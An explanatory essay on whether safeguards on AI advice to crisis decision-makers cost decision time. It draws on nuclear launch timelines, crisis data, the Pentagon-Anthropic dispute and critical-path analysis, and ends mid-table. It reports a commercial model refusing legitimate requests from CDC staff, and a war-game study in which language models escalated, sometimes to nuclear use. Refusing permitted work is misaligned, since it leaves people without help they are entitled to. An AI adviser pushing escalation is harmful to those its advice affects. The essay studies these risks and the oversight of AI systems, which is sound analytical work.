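# Which safeguards on AI advice slow crisis decisions, and which cost little time

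## AI advice in a national crisis and the time leaders have

An AI adviser is an AI system that summarises information, assesses a situation or recommends a course of action to decision-makers. Militaries usually call it an AI decision-support system. Many use a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text and answers questions in ordinary words. Governments have begun to use AI advisers for work that informs decisions during international crises, such as sifting intelligence, drawing up options and drafting papers for ministers and generals.

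AI advice can be wrong, an adversary can tamper with it, and the people who receive it can trust it too much. Researchers and officials have proposed safeguards, meaning rules, technical features or procedures that limit the harm bad advice can do. A common reply, the speed objection, is that safeguards slow a state down against its rivals. The strength of this objection depends on how long a safeguard takes and how long leaders have to decide, which may be anything from a few minutes to many weeks.

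### What an AI adviser does

The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, which the US military uses mainly to find and assign targets. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists six functions that define such a system. It takes in all kinds of data (sensor reports, imagery, intelligence, weather, supply records, social media) and keeps a single body of knowledge up to date. It uses that knowledge to generate findings suited to each user's job. Users can build their own displays and reports. The software automates some of the steps in carrying out a decision, such as writing a correctly formatted target assignment and sending it to the right unit. It shares the same body of knowledge among headquarters, and it connects directly to older systems so that nobody has to retype data.

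Users get different information depending on their post. An air defender sees airborne objects that might be threats and the units able to intercept them. A supply planner sees which units will run short of ammunition first. For a combatant commander, the general or admiral in charge of US forces across a region, the system might flag unusual behaviour by an adversary, assess the risk and suggest ways to reduce or deter it. Such advice is already close to what a president or prime minister would want in a crisis, although most public information about these systems concerns targeting.

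Maven's reputation rests largely on one comparison. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that by 2022, 20 people in the XVIII Airborne Corps, a US Army headquarters, could do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps' first trial of the system, in August 2020, had not gone especially well. The comparison shows a huge saving in labour, but it doesn't show how much sooner a commander could act, and much besides AI changed in those nineteen years. The evidence on speed is weaker. Admiral Brad Cooper, quoted in the same study, wrote in March 2026 that AI tools can turn processes that took hours, and sometimes days, into seconds, while humans keep the final decision on what to shoot.

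The system has spread quickly. It had 20,000 active users in 2025, and every combatant command held licences by early 2026. In September 2026, a Pentagon official put the number of personnel using it above 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Croxton (2026) reported the same month, in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, that the Pentagon's AI chief said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems. This consolidation matters for safeguards because a staff that once had several tools to compare may now have one shared picture, and an error in it reaches everybody.

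Further growth depends less on software than on data. In the two cases that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco examined, ammunition supply and air operations planning, individual units held much of the necessary information in slides and spreadsheets. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI memorandum gave its central AI office the authority to tackle this problem. Outside the United States, Ukraine has its Delta system, Israel has Gospel and Lavender, and China is experimenting with AI decision support at the tactical and strategic levels.

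### Five controls on the advice

The debate centers on five safeguards. Logging records what the system received, what it produced and who used the result. Provenance marking attaches a label or signed data to content to show where it came from and whether AI made or altered it. Human sign-off requires a named person to approve AI advice before anyone passes it on or acts on it. An independent analysis channel uses people, another AI system or different sensors to produce a second assessment without the first system's output. A ban on AI in nuclear launch decisions keeps AI out of some or all of the steps that lead to an order to fire.

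Any of these safeguards could make a leader decide too late. Whether one does depends on the decision window, which is the time between the event that requires a decision and the moment an option is lost.

### Windows of days, hours and minutes

The most careful public treatment of such windows comes from nuclear planning. In 2018 the US Congress ordered a study of ways to give the president more time to decide on the use of nuclear weapons. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, carried it out. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019), in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, drew on 33 interviews with specialists, a workshop and two table-top exercises. They divide a nuclear employment decision into three phases:

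- Situation assessment, in which warning sensors and analysts establish what has happened and what is coming.
- Development and evaluation of courses of action, in which planners draw up options and the president weighs them with advisers.
- Direction of the force, in which the president's order travels to the crews who carry it out.

Leaders can spend much of the available time moving back and forth between the assessment and options phases, because a better understanding of the situation changes which options make sense. A decision to use nuclear weapons is one possible result, not the default. Chambers and colleagues think people are wrong to picture these phases, as they often do, as a fixed sequence that ends in a launch.

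An AI adviser could be used in any phase. It could combine data and flag unusual behaviour during assessment, suggest responses in the options phase, and automatically format and send messages, which is a small part of direction. The study recommended better tools for presenting critical information to a president, on the grounds that they would help the president understand the situation more quickly. AI might therefore save some of the time that safeguards on it would take, at least where its output is sound.

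The study separates "constrained" windows, which last hours or a few days, from "highly constrained" windows, which last only minutes. Three situations could produce either kind.

In the most likely scenario, an adversary has already used a nuclear weapon in a regional war. The United States would be under pressure to respond before more strikes followed, its military position worsened and its allies' resolve weakened. Chambers and colleagues estimate that this would leave hours or a few days to decide, with no fixed deadline. A president could take longer, but the risk would grow with the delay.

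In another situation, the United States might want to destroy an adversary's nuclear forces before they fire. With explicit warning of an imminent launch, leaders could have minutes or hours to act. According to the study, intelligence about the adversary's intentions would more likely be ambiguous. Leaders would then have no clear deadline either, but the chance of acting too late would grow as they waited.

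The clearest case of a president having only minutes to decide is an attack that threatens US nuclear forces or the command system itself. The president must then decide whether to fire land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them. The study describes this as the least likely of the three situations and the most dangerous.

When leaders have little time, they can make two kinds of mistake. They may misread the situation and order a strike that is disproportionate or based on a false warning, or they may fail to act in time when acting would have helped. The second risk is a valid reason to object to safeguards that slow decisions. But Chambers and colleagues list time pressure as only one source of miscalculation, along with bad assumptions, groupthink, information overload and cognitive bias. Safeguards on AI advice address several of these, so removing a safeguard to save time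 could raise the overall risk of error.

Outside the nuclear case, the range of times is even wider. The US military plans its daily air sorties on a 72-hour cycle, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who think AI could shorten it greatly. Since the 1980s, the Patriot and Aegis air defence systems have been able to engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once their operators switch that mode on. Nobody briefs a head of government during such an engagement, so the shortest window in which national leaders would receive advice is the one for launching under attack.

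### Launch under attack, minute by minute

Launch under attack means firing nuclear missiles after an enemy attack is detected and before its warheads land. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), a briefing paper for Congress, a long-range missile from Russian territory would reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and one from a submarine close to US shores might take half that. Everything from detection to launch has to happen within that time.

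The time available for a decision starts running when satellites detect the missiles. Ground radars in Alaska, Greenland and the United Kingdom provide more readings, and analysts run a series of checks to establish whether there is a threat. If there seems to be one, officials convene an emergency conference that connects the president with the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military advisers. The head of Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces, explains the options for retaliation. The president can choose from prepared plans in the briefcase called the "football" or, if time allows, ask for an alternative.

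*Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018) gives times for the later steps in a nuclear launch. In some high-threat situations, the briefing may shrink to 30 seconds, after which the president may have six minutes or less to deliberate and decide. The president then takes a few seconds to confirm his or her identity with a code from a card. The Pentagon war room prepares a launch order shorter than a tweet and sends it within a couple of minutes. Underground crews need a little more than a minute to complete their checklist. As many as 400 missiles could leave their silos less than five minutes after the president gives the order, and they cannot be recalled.

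Counting backwards from impact with Blair's figures gives the latest schedule on which the silo missiles would still get away:

| Step | Time for the step | Missile from Russian territory (30-minute flight) | Missile from a nearby submarine (15-minute flight) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detect the launch, check the warning, convene the conference | Whatever remains | Minute 0 to 18½ | Minute 0 to 3½ |
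| Brief the president | 30 seconds | Minute 18½ to 19 | Minute 3½ to 4 |
| President deliberates and decides | 6 minutes | Minute 19 to 25 | Minute 4 to 10 |
| Authenticate, send the order, launch | 5 minutes | Minute 25 to 30 | Minute 10 to 15 |

These figures come from simple subtraction and leave no margin for delay or error. Planners of a real command system would want a margin, and the president's six minutes are the obvious place to take it from. In the submarine column, giving the president the full six minutes leaves the warning staff three and a half minutes to detect the attack, decide that it is real and get the president on the line. Even getting people on the call is unreliable. Blair reported that in exercises and real incidents over the preceding decade, word often failed to reach key advisers in time, and sometimes none of them joined the call.

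Estimates of how long the president would have to decide differ. The Congressional Research Service reports that analysts put it at less than 10 minutes. Lewis estimates two to three minutes at best in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, a timeline for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit. The headline of Lewis's 2016 article in *Foreign Policy* included the phrase "four-minute window".

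These estimates conflict less than they seem to. Ten minutes is a maximum, and it includes the time needed to absorb the information, review the options and choose between them. Lewis counts only the time after officials have determined that an attack is under way, including whether the warning might be false, and stops counting early enough for the missiles to be launched. All the estimates are reconstructions, since no president has had to make this decision. The difference still matters for safeguards, because a check that delays the president by one minute would use a third to a half of Lewis's window, but possibly little more than a tenth of the higher estimate.

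If time ran out, the president would lose the chance to fire the threatened silo missiles but could still retaliate, because missile submarines on patrol are very hard to find and bombers can leave their bases given enough warning. Chambers and colleagues point out that an attack on a small number of silos would leave hundreds of other missiles intact, so there would be little reason to hurry. They expect severe pressure only in a massive strike that seemed likely to succeed, and they note that successive US administrations have had a policy of not relying on launch under attack.

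Blair doubted that the policy describes what would happen. He quoted General Lee Butler, a former head of US strategic forces, who said that in practice the military had built a system that pushed the president towards launching before the first warhead arrived. Blair wrote that nuclear exercises were still rehearsing that kind of pressure in 2018. Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement because the operating procedures are secret. If Blair was right, a president might feel bound to decide within minutes even when the survival of the submarines made it possible to wait.

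### Thirteen days in October 1962

The Cuban missile crisis is the standard example of a nuclear crisis with time to think. On 16 October 1962 President John F. Kennedy learned that US reconnaissance photographs showed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. He and a small group of advisers deliberated in secret for most of a week. On 22 October he announced a naval "quarantine" of the island, and on 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. The crisis lasted thirteen days, and Kennedy had about six of them to choose the first American move.

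Much of the discussion on the first day favoured an air strike. In a television interview that December, Kennedy said that if he had been forced to act within the first 24 hours, he would probably not have chosen as prudently. His brother Robert, the attorney general, wrote in his memoir *Thirteen Days* that he believed a one-day deadline would have led the group to a quite different course with far greater risks. Both men were looking back on a decision that had turned out well and had reason to present the deliberations in a good light. But their accounts are consistent with the meetings, in which support moved from a strike to the quarantine as the days passed.

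Kennedy had those six days because the missile sites were still under construction and Soviet leaders did not know what the Americans had seen. A leak could have cut them short. Later in the crisis he had less time. On 27 October a Soviet missile brought down an American reconnaissance aircraft over Cuba, and Kennedy had to decide within hours whether to strike the site responsible, though he held off. Even a long crisis can include decisions that must be made within hours, so its length is an imperfect guide to the time leaders have.

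### How common each window is

The International Crisis Behavior project is the best-measured guide available to the time leaders have in a crisis. It is a long-running academic catalogue of crises between states since the end of the First World War. Brecher and Wilkenfeld (2003), in *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918–2001*, define a foreign policy crisis as a situation in which a state's top leaders perceive a threat to basic values, a finite time to respond, and a high probability of military hostilities. Every case in the collection therefore involves some time pressure.

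The International Crisis Behavior Project's *Version 16* covers 512 international crises between 1918 and 2021, with 1,131 entries for the states involved. That is about five new crises a year, so decisions under a perceived deadline are a routine part of international politics.

Most of these crises are slow. Chiba and Johnson (2019), in *Military Coalitions and Crisis Duration*, used the project's data to measure the length of 255 two-sided crises between 1946 and 2001. The shortest lasted 2 days and the longest 1,462. The median of 70 days describes a typical crisis better than the mean of about 146, because a few very long crises raise the mean. Chiba and Johnson also estimate that a military coalition tends to make a crisis about 284 days longer, partly because the partners must bargain with each other before they can bargain with the adversary. In the Berlin crisis that began in 1958,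 the Western powers needed several rounds of talks to agree on a reply to Moscow.

The 70 days may not be spare time, for two reasons. First, Chiba and Johnson cite evidence that longer crises are more likely to turn violent, so delay may add risk, though hard disputes may simply be both longer and more violent. Second, the most important moves may come early. In *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis*, a 2024 report for US Strategic Command, Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues studied the opening moves of 300 crises between 1963 and 2019: the challenger's first act, the defender's response and the challenger's reply. They see some indication that this stage is the most prone to escalation, because neither side yet understands the other's limits or how the other will interpret its actions.

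A government's response time would therefore be a better measure of how long leaders had to decide than the length of the crisis. For each state, the project's coders record the number of days between the event that triggered its crisis and its main response. They count the day of the trigger as day one, so a response after ten minutes and one after ten hours on the same day are recorded identically. The data can distinguish days from weeks, but they cannot show how often leaders had only minutes.

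Evidence is also thin on crises that leave leaders only minutes to decide, because no country has ever launched a large nuclear attack on another. The nearest approaches have been false missile warnings. Chambers and colleagues write that staff identified all of these as false before a president had to decide whether to launch. But Blair reported that, because missile launches had increased around the world, presidents had several times been alerted to an ambiguous threat while it was still unfolding. Although such short crises are rare next to the hundreds that ran for weeks or months, they carry the highest stakes, since a mistaken launch could start a nuclear war and a successful disarming strike would threaten the attacked state's existence.

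## The speed objection and the two kinds of speed it joins

The speed objection is harder to weigh because its holders don't confine it to crises that leave leaders only minutes. Its most prominent official statement covers all of military AI and describes a race. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, signed a memorandum on the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. He wrote that "speed wins" and told senior leaders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means how well an AI system's behaviour matches what people want from it.

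Hegseth backed the slogan with orders that military users should have the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release, and that officials must treat this as a primary criterion when they buy models. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that Congress has not written into law. Hegseth wants officials to clear away "blockers" in areas including testing, certification and permission to run software on military networks. Seven flagship projects, including one for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", must report monthly on their "deployment velocity" and "operational cycle time".

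Another version of the objection is that human review of an AI system's recommendations slows decisions. A contributor to The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, imagines a contest between two states. In one, AI gathers and interprets information and a person decides what to do. In the other, AI also decides and acts. The first state can cut the time spent gathering and interpreting information almost to nothing, but it can still act only as fast as the person decides, which makes human review "both a safeguard and a structural disadvantage". The contributor's main example is cyber defence, where a defender whose repairs wait for human review will lose to a rival whose AI can turn a newly found software flaw into a weapon within minutes.

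The contributor applies this argument only to a specific class of decisions and wants people to keep making most others, including those in planning and intelligence analysis. That exception covers most of what an AI adviser would do for a president or prime minister.

### The objection as premises

Put together, these statements amount to an argument with five premises:

1. In a conflict or crisis, the side that gets from new information to action sooner has an advantage.
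2. AI speeds up that process, so a state without the best available AI will fall behind.
3. Rivals are adopting military AI quickly and will not accept the same safeguards.
4. Safeguards take time.
5. The advantage a state loses in that time matters more than the errors its safeguards would prevent.

The conclusion is that the state should reject its safeguards or loosen them.

Several of these premises are open to doubt. Acting first is an advantage in shooting down a missile, but Kennedy believed he chose better in 1962 because he had days to think. Outsiders can't easily check which safeguards a rival has adopted, and a rival that acts on bad advice may only make its mistakes sooner. The most important weakness is in the claim that safeguards take time. Nearly all of them do, but some take months of an engineer's time in peacetime and others take minutes of a president's time during an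 attack. The argument depends on safeguards taking up the president's time, but much of the evidence for it is about the engineer's.

### A call to Anthropic during a missile attack

The most public dispute over the speed objection involved a safeguard that would have delayed a decision, though it is unclear whether anyone proposed it. Anthropic is a US company that makes Claude, a language model that American intelligence and defence agencies have used since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop all its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, which barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, then put a series of wartime scenarios to the company.

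In one scenario, hypersonic missiles are heading for the United States and Claude could help to stop them. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, gave the first public account of an exchange about this scenario between the Pentagon and Anthropic. People familiar with the administration told him that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said the Pentagon should check with the company during the attack. An Anthropic spokesman called this "patently false" and said that every version of the company's proposed contract would have allowed missile defence.

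Michael told Pirate Wires (2026), a technology news outlet, that he had described a barrage that left 90 seconds to act. He said Anthropic's side replied that this might be an exception but he should "just call me every time", and that 20 people in the room could confirm it. In a sworn statement, he dated the meeting to 4 December 2025 and said the Pentagon would have had to call the company "in real time" for permission to cross one of its red lines. A defence official told the Washington Post that the scenario involved an intercontinental ballistic missile and that the meeting took place in January (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic denied that version too.

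The two sides may disagree less about missiles than these accounts suggest. In a podcast interview covered in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, Michael said the company had offered him exceptions for the hypersonic missile and for a drone swarm. He objected that a list of exceptions could never be complete, because he could not predict every use of AI over the next 20 years. By his account, the argument was about emergencies that nobody had thought of when they wrote the contract.

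A call for permission would delay firing because the crew could not place it before the missile appeared and could not fire until they had an answer. Someone would have to reach the right person at the company, explain the situation and wait for a decision. If that took one minute, it would use two-thirds of Michael's 90 seconds, and an unanswered call could use all of them. The call would also add little safety, since a company executive would know less about the attack than the crew did.

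An exception written into the contract beforehand would take no time during the attack. Michael's objection to lists is still fair, because an officer facing an unlisted emergency would have to choose between calling and breaking the contract. But the contract was the only barrier. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) found it undisputed that Anthropic could not see, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. Judge Rita Lin also found no evidence that the company had sought any part in operational decisions beyond its usage policies. Her findings do not settle what Amodei said in December, but they mean the Pentagon could have fired first and argued about the contract afterwards.

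The Pentagon and its supporters worry more broadly that a supplier's restrictions could make the tool fail when troops need it. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a supplier's power to withhold, change or set conditions on a vital technology creates an operational risk, even if the supplier intends no sabotage. The D.C. Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court in Washington, was persuaded by this argument and upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic as a "supply chain risk" by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The majority cited the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A month earlier, Lin had struck down a parallel designation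 under a different law as unlawful retaliation. In October 2026, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed as open in November.

A model that refuses legitimate requests can waste time. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude rejected some prompts from staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem by adapting the model's setup to the agency's work. If the refusals had first appeared during an epidemic, the staff would have lost time they needed. Trying the model on realistic tasks beforehand is the way to prevent such delays, so the court's fear of unexpected failure is a reason for more testing.

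The missile case also has limited relevance to advice for leaders. It concerns weapons that must fire faster than a person can react, and none of the five safeguards on AI advice requires permission from an outside company.

### Adoption speed and decision tempo

Adoption speed is how quickly an organisation buys, approves and fields new AI systems, and officials measure it in weeks, months or years. Decision tempo is how quickly a government or command moves from receiving new information to carrying out an order. In a crisis, that may take days, hours or minutes.

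Hegseth's strategy measures both kinds of speed. Deployment velocity measures adoption, and operational cycle time, which he does not define, appears to measure tempo. But he puts both under the rule that speed wins, and most of the obstacles he lists affect only adoption. A minister answering an ultimatum does not have to wait for a contracting officer or a hiring panel. Data sharing is a partial exception, because an analyst who learns mid-crisis that another agency holds a vital file must wait for access. Hegseth ordered officials to justify any refusal of his AI office's data requests within seven days, which is quick for a bureaucracy but longer than Kennedy took to choose the quarantine.

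Anthropic waited 18 months for the security vetting that let it work on classified projects with the Pentagon. The wait greatly slowed adoption, but it would not have slowed any decision in a crisis that began a week after the vetting ended.

### Safeguards that a state pays for in advance

Testing is the clearest case. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon's evaluators and outside cloud companies check the security and behaviour of a new Claude model before the Pentagon uses it in operations. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with earlier baselines and human answers. A deployed model does not change by itself, and Anthropic can update it only by training a new model to replace it. The test results therefore still apply when a crisis begins, and nobody has to rerun the tests before reading the model's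 advice.

Tests can't cover everything. A crisis may produce situations that no evaluator imagined, or an adversary may plant false information for the model to find. Those gaps are a reason to have other checks during the crisis, and these may take time, but the earlier testing still doesn't delay the decision.

Certification works the same way, since it is a formal decision that a system has passed its tests and may run on a given network. Training takes staff away from other duties for hours or days, but it should make them faster in a crisis, because they will already know which of the system's answers need checking. All three would delay a crisis decision only if a government tried to introduce a new system after the crisis had started. It would then have to wait for approval, use an emergency waiver or keep using its existing tools.

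Configuration, which means choosing a model's settings and standing instructions, can take very little time. Elbaum and Panter (2025) showed this in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* by adapting a war game in which earlier researchers had found that several commercial models tended to escalate, sometimes to nuclear use. The same language model played all eight imaginary nations, which interacted for 14 simulated days. Each day they chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. Every action carried a score, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation.

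Elbaum and Panter used Mistral-7B, a small, freely available model with little safety training. They expected it to escalate readily and so be hard to restrain. They tried two kinds of change and ran the game ten times for each version. One was to lower the model's "temperature", a setting that controls how random its word choices are. The other was to add fewer than 50 words to instructions of about 1,800 words.

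| Change | Average escalation score per nation | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature lowered to 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature lowered to 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Short summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | 8% |
| Instruction to balance goals against the risk of unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation first | 2.76 | 57% |

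The lowest temperature and the de-escalation instruction each cut violent escalation by more than 80%. With the de-escalation instruction, the model took no nuclear actions in any of the ten games. Giving it facts about escalation did much less than making it reason about escalation before it acted.

A user can change the temperature once, long before a crisis, and the change adds no time afterwards. The two reasoning instructions add some time because they ask the model to write up to 250 words of private thoughts before choosing. Elbaum and Panter did not time this step, but a language model can usually write that much in seconds.

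The results are weaker evidence of good advice, because the study covered one small model and one starting scenario and did not measure whether the nations achieved their goals. If a model becomes more peaceful when someone tells it to consider peace, that is evidence that it follows instructions, not that it has good judgment. The same instruction could lead an adviser to play down a military response that leaders ought to consider. Elbaum and Panter accept that some escalation is desirable and recommend adjusting models to the user's needs. They also think calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their study supports the narrower point that a user can greatly change a model's behaviour with almost no delay.

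### Old tools and untrusted tools

People who raise the speed objection can reasonably reply that a crisis can come at any moment, and if testing has delayed a new system, commanders will face the crisis with an older one. Hegseth made this point when he wrote that the department could not work with models "months or years old". Slow adoption can therefore reduce decision tempo. If Admiral Cooper is right that AI tools turn hours of work into seconds, a headquarters without them will lose far more time in a crisis than any reviewer would take.

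This reply gets stronger the more often better models appear. Suppose testing delays each model by two months. If developers release an improved model every six months, commanders will be one version behind for a third of the time. If they release one every month, commanders will always be about two versions behind. But even then, commanders have a working model that evaluators have tested and staff have learned to use. They lose the difference between that model and the newest one, which may be large for some tasks and trivial for others.

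The reply to this objection is that people use a tool less, or check it more, when they have no reason to trust it. Mieke Eoyang, a former Pentagon official for cyber policy, argued in Defense One's *Military AI needs guardrails* that suitable limits keep AI adoption on track and should not be seen as slowing it down. The contributor to The Cipher Brief regards human review as a handicap in some contests but agrees about testing. If reviewers have to redo the system's work, there is little point in using it, and the trust that would let them stop comes from tests and experience under realistic conditions.

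Skipping tests before a crisis can slow work during it. Suppose an analyst needs 60 minutes to write an assessment, and an AI system can draft one in five minutes. If the analyst knows from testing where the system tends to go wrong, checking the draft may take only ten minutes, for a total of 15. If nobody has tested the system, checking may take 50 minutes, for a total of 55, and using AI saves only five minutes.

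These figures are invented, and neither Eoyang nor the Cipher Brief contributor offers measurements of how testing changes the way staff use AI. Under pressure, the analyst may instead skip the checking and pass the draft on. The untested system would then be as fast as the tested one, but the missing tests would lead to errors instead of delay. Even so, Michael's own complaint against Anthropic, that he needed a partner who would not "wig out in the middle", was about reliability, and getting a model a month sooner is of little use to a commander who fears it will fail during an operation.

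Governments can remove some of the delay in adopting AI without weakening any safeguard, because that delay has nothing to do with reliability. Hegseth's memorandum also calls for "reciprocity" in approvals, under which one part of the Pentagon accepts a security authorisation that another part has already granted. This spares officials from repeating paperwork and gets the system to its users sooner. Waiving the tests would save time too, but staff would know less about when to believe the system.

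## How to measure the time a safeguard costs

A safeguard's time cost is the difference between two lengths of the same decision process, one with the safeguard and one without it. Staff do many steps at once, so adding up everyone's working time would give the wrong answer. The length that matters is that of the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another before a decision:

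Added delay = critical path with the safeguard − critical path without it

A safeguard makes an otherwise timely decision late only if the delay it adds exceeds the slack, which is the decision window minus the time the process needs without the safeguard. Suppose a government has six hours to answer an ultimatum and normally needs four. It has two hours of slack, so it could add a 90-minute check and still answer in time. Two such checks in a row would make it an hour late. Officials therefore have to add up the delays from all the safeguards on a decision before comparing the total with the slack.

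### One check in two places

Engineers developed critical-path analysis in the late 1950s to schedule large industrial projects. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), in *Best Practice 6*, a guide for US federal programmes, illustrates it with work on the interior of a house. Workers lay the floors in six days, then install the kitchen cabinets in two and fit the plumbing in three, so the job takes 11 days. The laundry room cabinets take one day, and other workers can install them during the two days of work on the kitchen cabinets. The laundry room work could therefore start a day late without delaying the house. GAO calls that spare day "float". Float is the spare time for a single step, as distinct from slack, which is the spare time for the whole decision.

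The same method works for a crisis staff. The times below are invented:

| Step | Minutes | Cannot start until staff have |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collect reports | 20 | – |
| AI adviser drafts an assessment | 5 | The reports |
| Planners write options | 40 | The assessment |
| Diplomats consult an ally | 25 | The assessment |
| Staff brief the leader | 15 | The options and the ally's view |

The chain through the options takes 20 + 5 + 40 + 15 = 80 minutes, and the chain through the ally takes 65. The leader can therefore decide after 80 minutes, and the diplomats have 15 minutes of float.

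Suppose an analyst spends 15 minutes comparing the AI adviser's assessment with the original reports. If the planners must wait for the analyst to finish, the critical path grows from 80 to 95 minutes. The same check doesn't delay the decision if the planners start writing while the analyst works, because the chain of steps through the check then takes only 55 minutes.

If the analyst finds a serious error, the planners may have to start again. They would still finish no later than if they had waited, because either way they would start from the corrected assessment once the analyst had found the mistake. They would waste some effort, and the wrong assessment might keep influencing their thinking. The arrangement also needs a spare analyst, since one person can't check the assessment while writing options.

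A check can also delay a decision by only part of the check's length. If the analyst needed 50 minutes, the planners would finish first and wait ten minutes for the result.

GAO warns that the critical path changes as steps run early or late, and AI could change it a great deal. If a new tool let the planners write their options in ten minutes instead of 40, the diplomats' call would become the longest step, and the process would shrink by only 15 minutes. With the same tool but no ally to consult, the 15-minute check would take longer than the planners' work and add five minutes. A check that adds no time today may therefore cause delay as AI speeds up the work around it.

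### The 72-hour air tasking cycle

The joint air tasking cycle offers a real process on which to try the measure. Over about three days, US planners turn a commander's guidance into an air tasking order, which tells aircraft across a whole theatre what to do during one 24-hour day. The wait is unpopular with commanders. One of the two authors of *Beyond Targeting* watched it repeatedly frustrate General Tommy Franks during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco set out the stages and what AI could do in each:

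| Stage | Hours before flights begin | What AI could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Set objectives | 72 to 60 | Outside their study |
| Develop and rank targets | 60 to 36 | Replace scattered spreadsheets and slides with shared data |
| Match weapons to targets | Within 48 to 18 | Gather information, while people still make the choices |
| Assign and schedule aircraft | Within 48 to 18 | Draft a schedule in minutes for people to review |
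| Write and send the order | 18 to 12 | Generate the documents for people to approve |

They conclude that AI could speed up steps that take 60 of the 72 hours. That figure is the sum of the stages' lengths (24, 30 and 6 hours). But planners start matching weapons 12 hours before the target list is final, so the stages take only 48 hours on the clock. Adding up hours of checking in the same way would overstate the delay. In *The Tasking Cycle*, the U.S. Air Force likewise cautions that planners sometimes work in parallel on stages that its diagrams show in sequence.

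To see where a check would lengthen the cycle, an analyst has to divide its stages into smaller tasks. Three Air Force majors, Conner, Lambertson and Roberson, did this in 2005 in *Analyzing the Air Operations Center (AOC) Air Tasking Order (ATO) Process*. They took nominal times from a draft Air Force manual, filled gaps through interviews and modeled a war with 600 sorties a day. Their times are rough, but Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco compared them with those in the Air Force's 2024 manual and found that the two sets were about the same.

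In the model, ten tasks done one after another fill the 12 hours between 48 and 36 hours before the flights. For one task, lawyers spend an hour reviewing the draft target list against the law of armed conflict. The next task can't start until they finish, so their review adds a full hour to the cycle. If AI had ranked the targets, analysts might need an hour to check its ranking. Their check would add another hour if they did it after the legal review, but no time if they did it during the review and found no problems.

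Other checks can take much longer without delaying the order. While the target list goes through its 12 hours of reviews, the team that will write the attack plan is preparing. A three-hour check of the aircraft data AI gathered for that team could run at any point in that time. But the last task before the order goes out is a two-hour quality check, and anything added after it would make the order late and cut into the 12 hours left before the flights.

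Planners could also make time for new checks by removing old ones. Conner and colleagues described three of the reviews of the target list as largely redundant and wanted to merge them. Including preparation, these reviews take five hours in the model. If one merged review took two hours, planners would save three, more than enough for an hour-long check of the AI's work.

The Air Force must issue a new order every day, so planners who fall behind tend to hurry the later steps, which makes the effect of a delay harder to measure. Conner and colleagues give the example of guidance that arrives 30 minutes late. The target list that depends on it might also be 30 minutes late, or only 15 if the people writing it can speed up. Timing the list would then miss part of the delay's effect, which is that the work was rushed.

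### Many items and one reviewer

At any time, staff are working on five air tasking orders, each at a different stage. When Conner and colleagues overlaid the five schedules, they found that the team producing the orders needed twice its allotted staff at peak times. A check that appears to add no time to one order's schedule may therefore delay another order by taking people away from it.

This is a loss of throughput, the number of items staff can finish in a given time, which differs from delay to a single decision. A rule that held every recommendation for an hour would delay each decision by an hour, but staff could handle as many per day as before. If staff had to write a long report after each decision, the report wouldn't delay that decision, but writing it would leave them less time for the next one.

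Queueing theory shows how quickly a shortage of reviewers can cause delays. If one reviewer can clear μ items an hour and λ items arrive each hour, the mean time from an item's arrival to the end of its review is 1/(μ − λ) hours.

*The M/M/1 system*, a set of lecture notes from Eindhoven, derives this as follows. W is the mean time, and L is the average number of items present. On average, a new item has L items ahead of it, and the reviewer needs 1/μ hours for each of them and another 1/μ for the new one, so W = L/μ + 1/μ. By Little's law, the average number of items present equals the arrival rate times the average time each one stays, or L = λW. Substituting the second equation into the first gives W = 1/(μ − λ).

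MIT OpenCourseWare's *M/M/1 Queue* separates this total into waiting and review. For a reviewer who can clear 20 items an hour, each review takes three minutes on average and the rest is waiting:

| Items arriving per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Mean wait | Mean total time |
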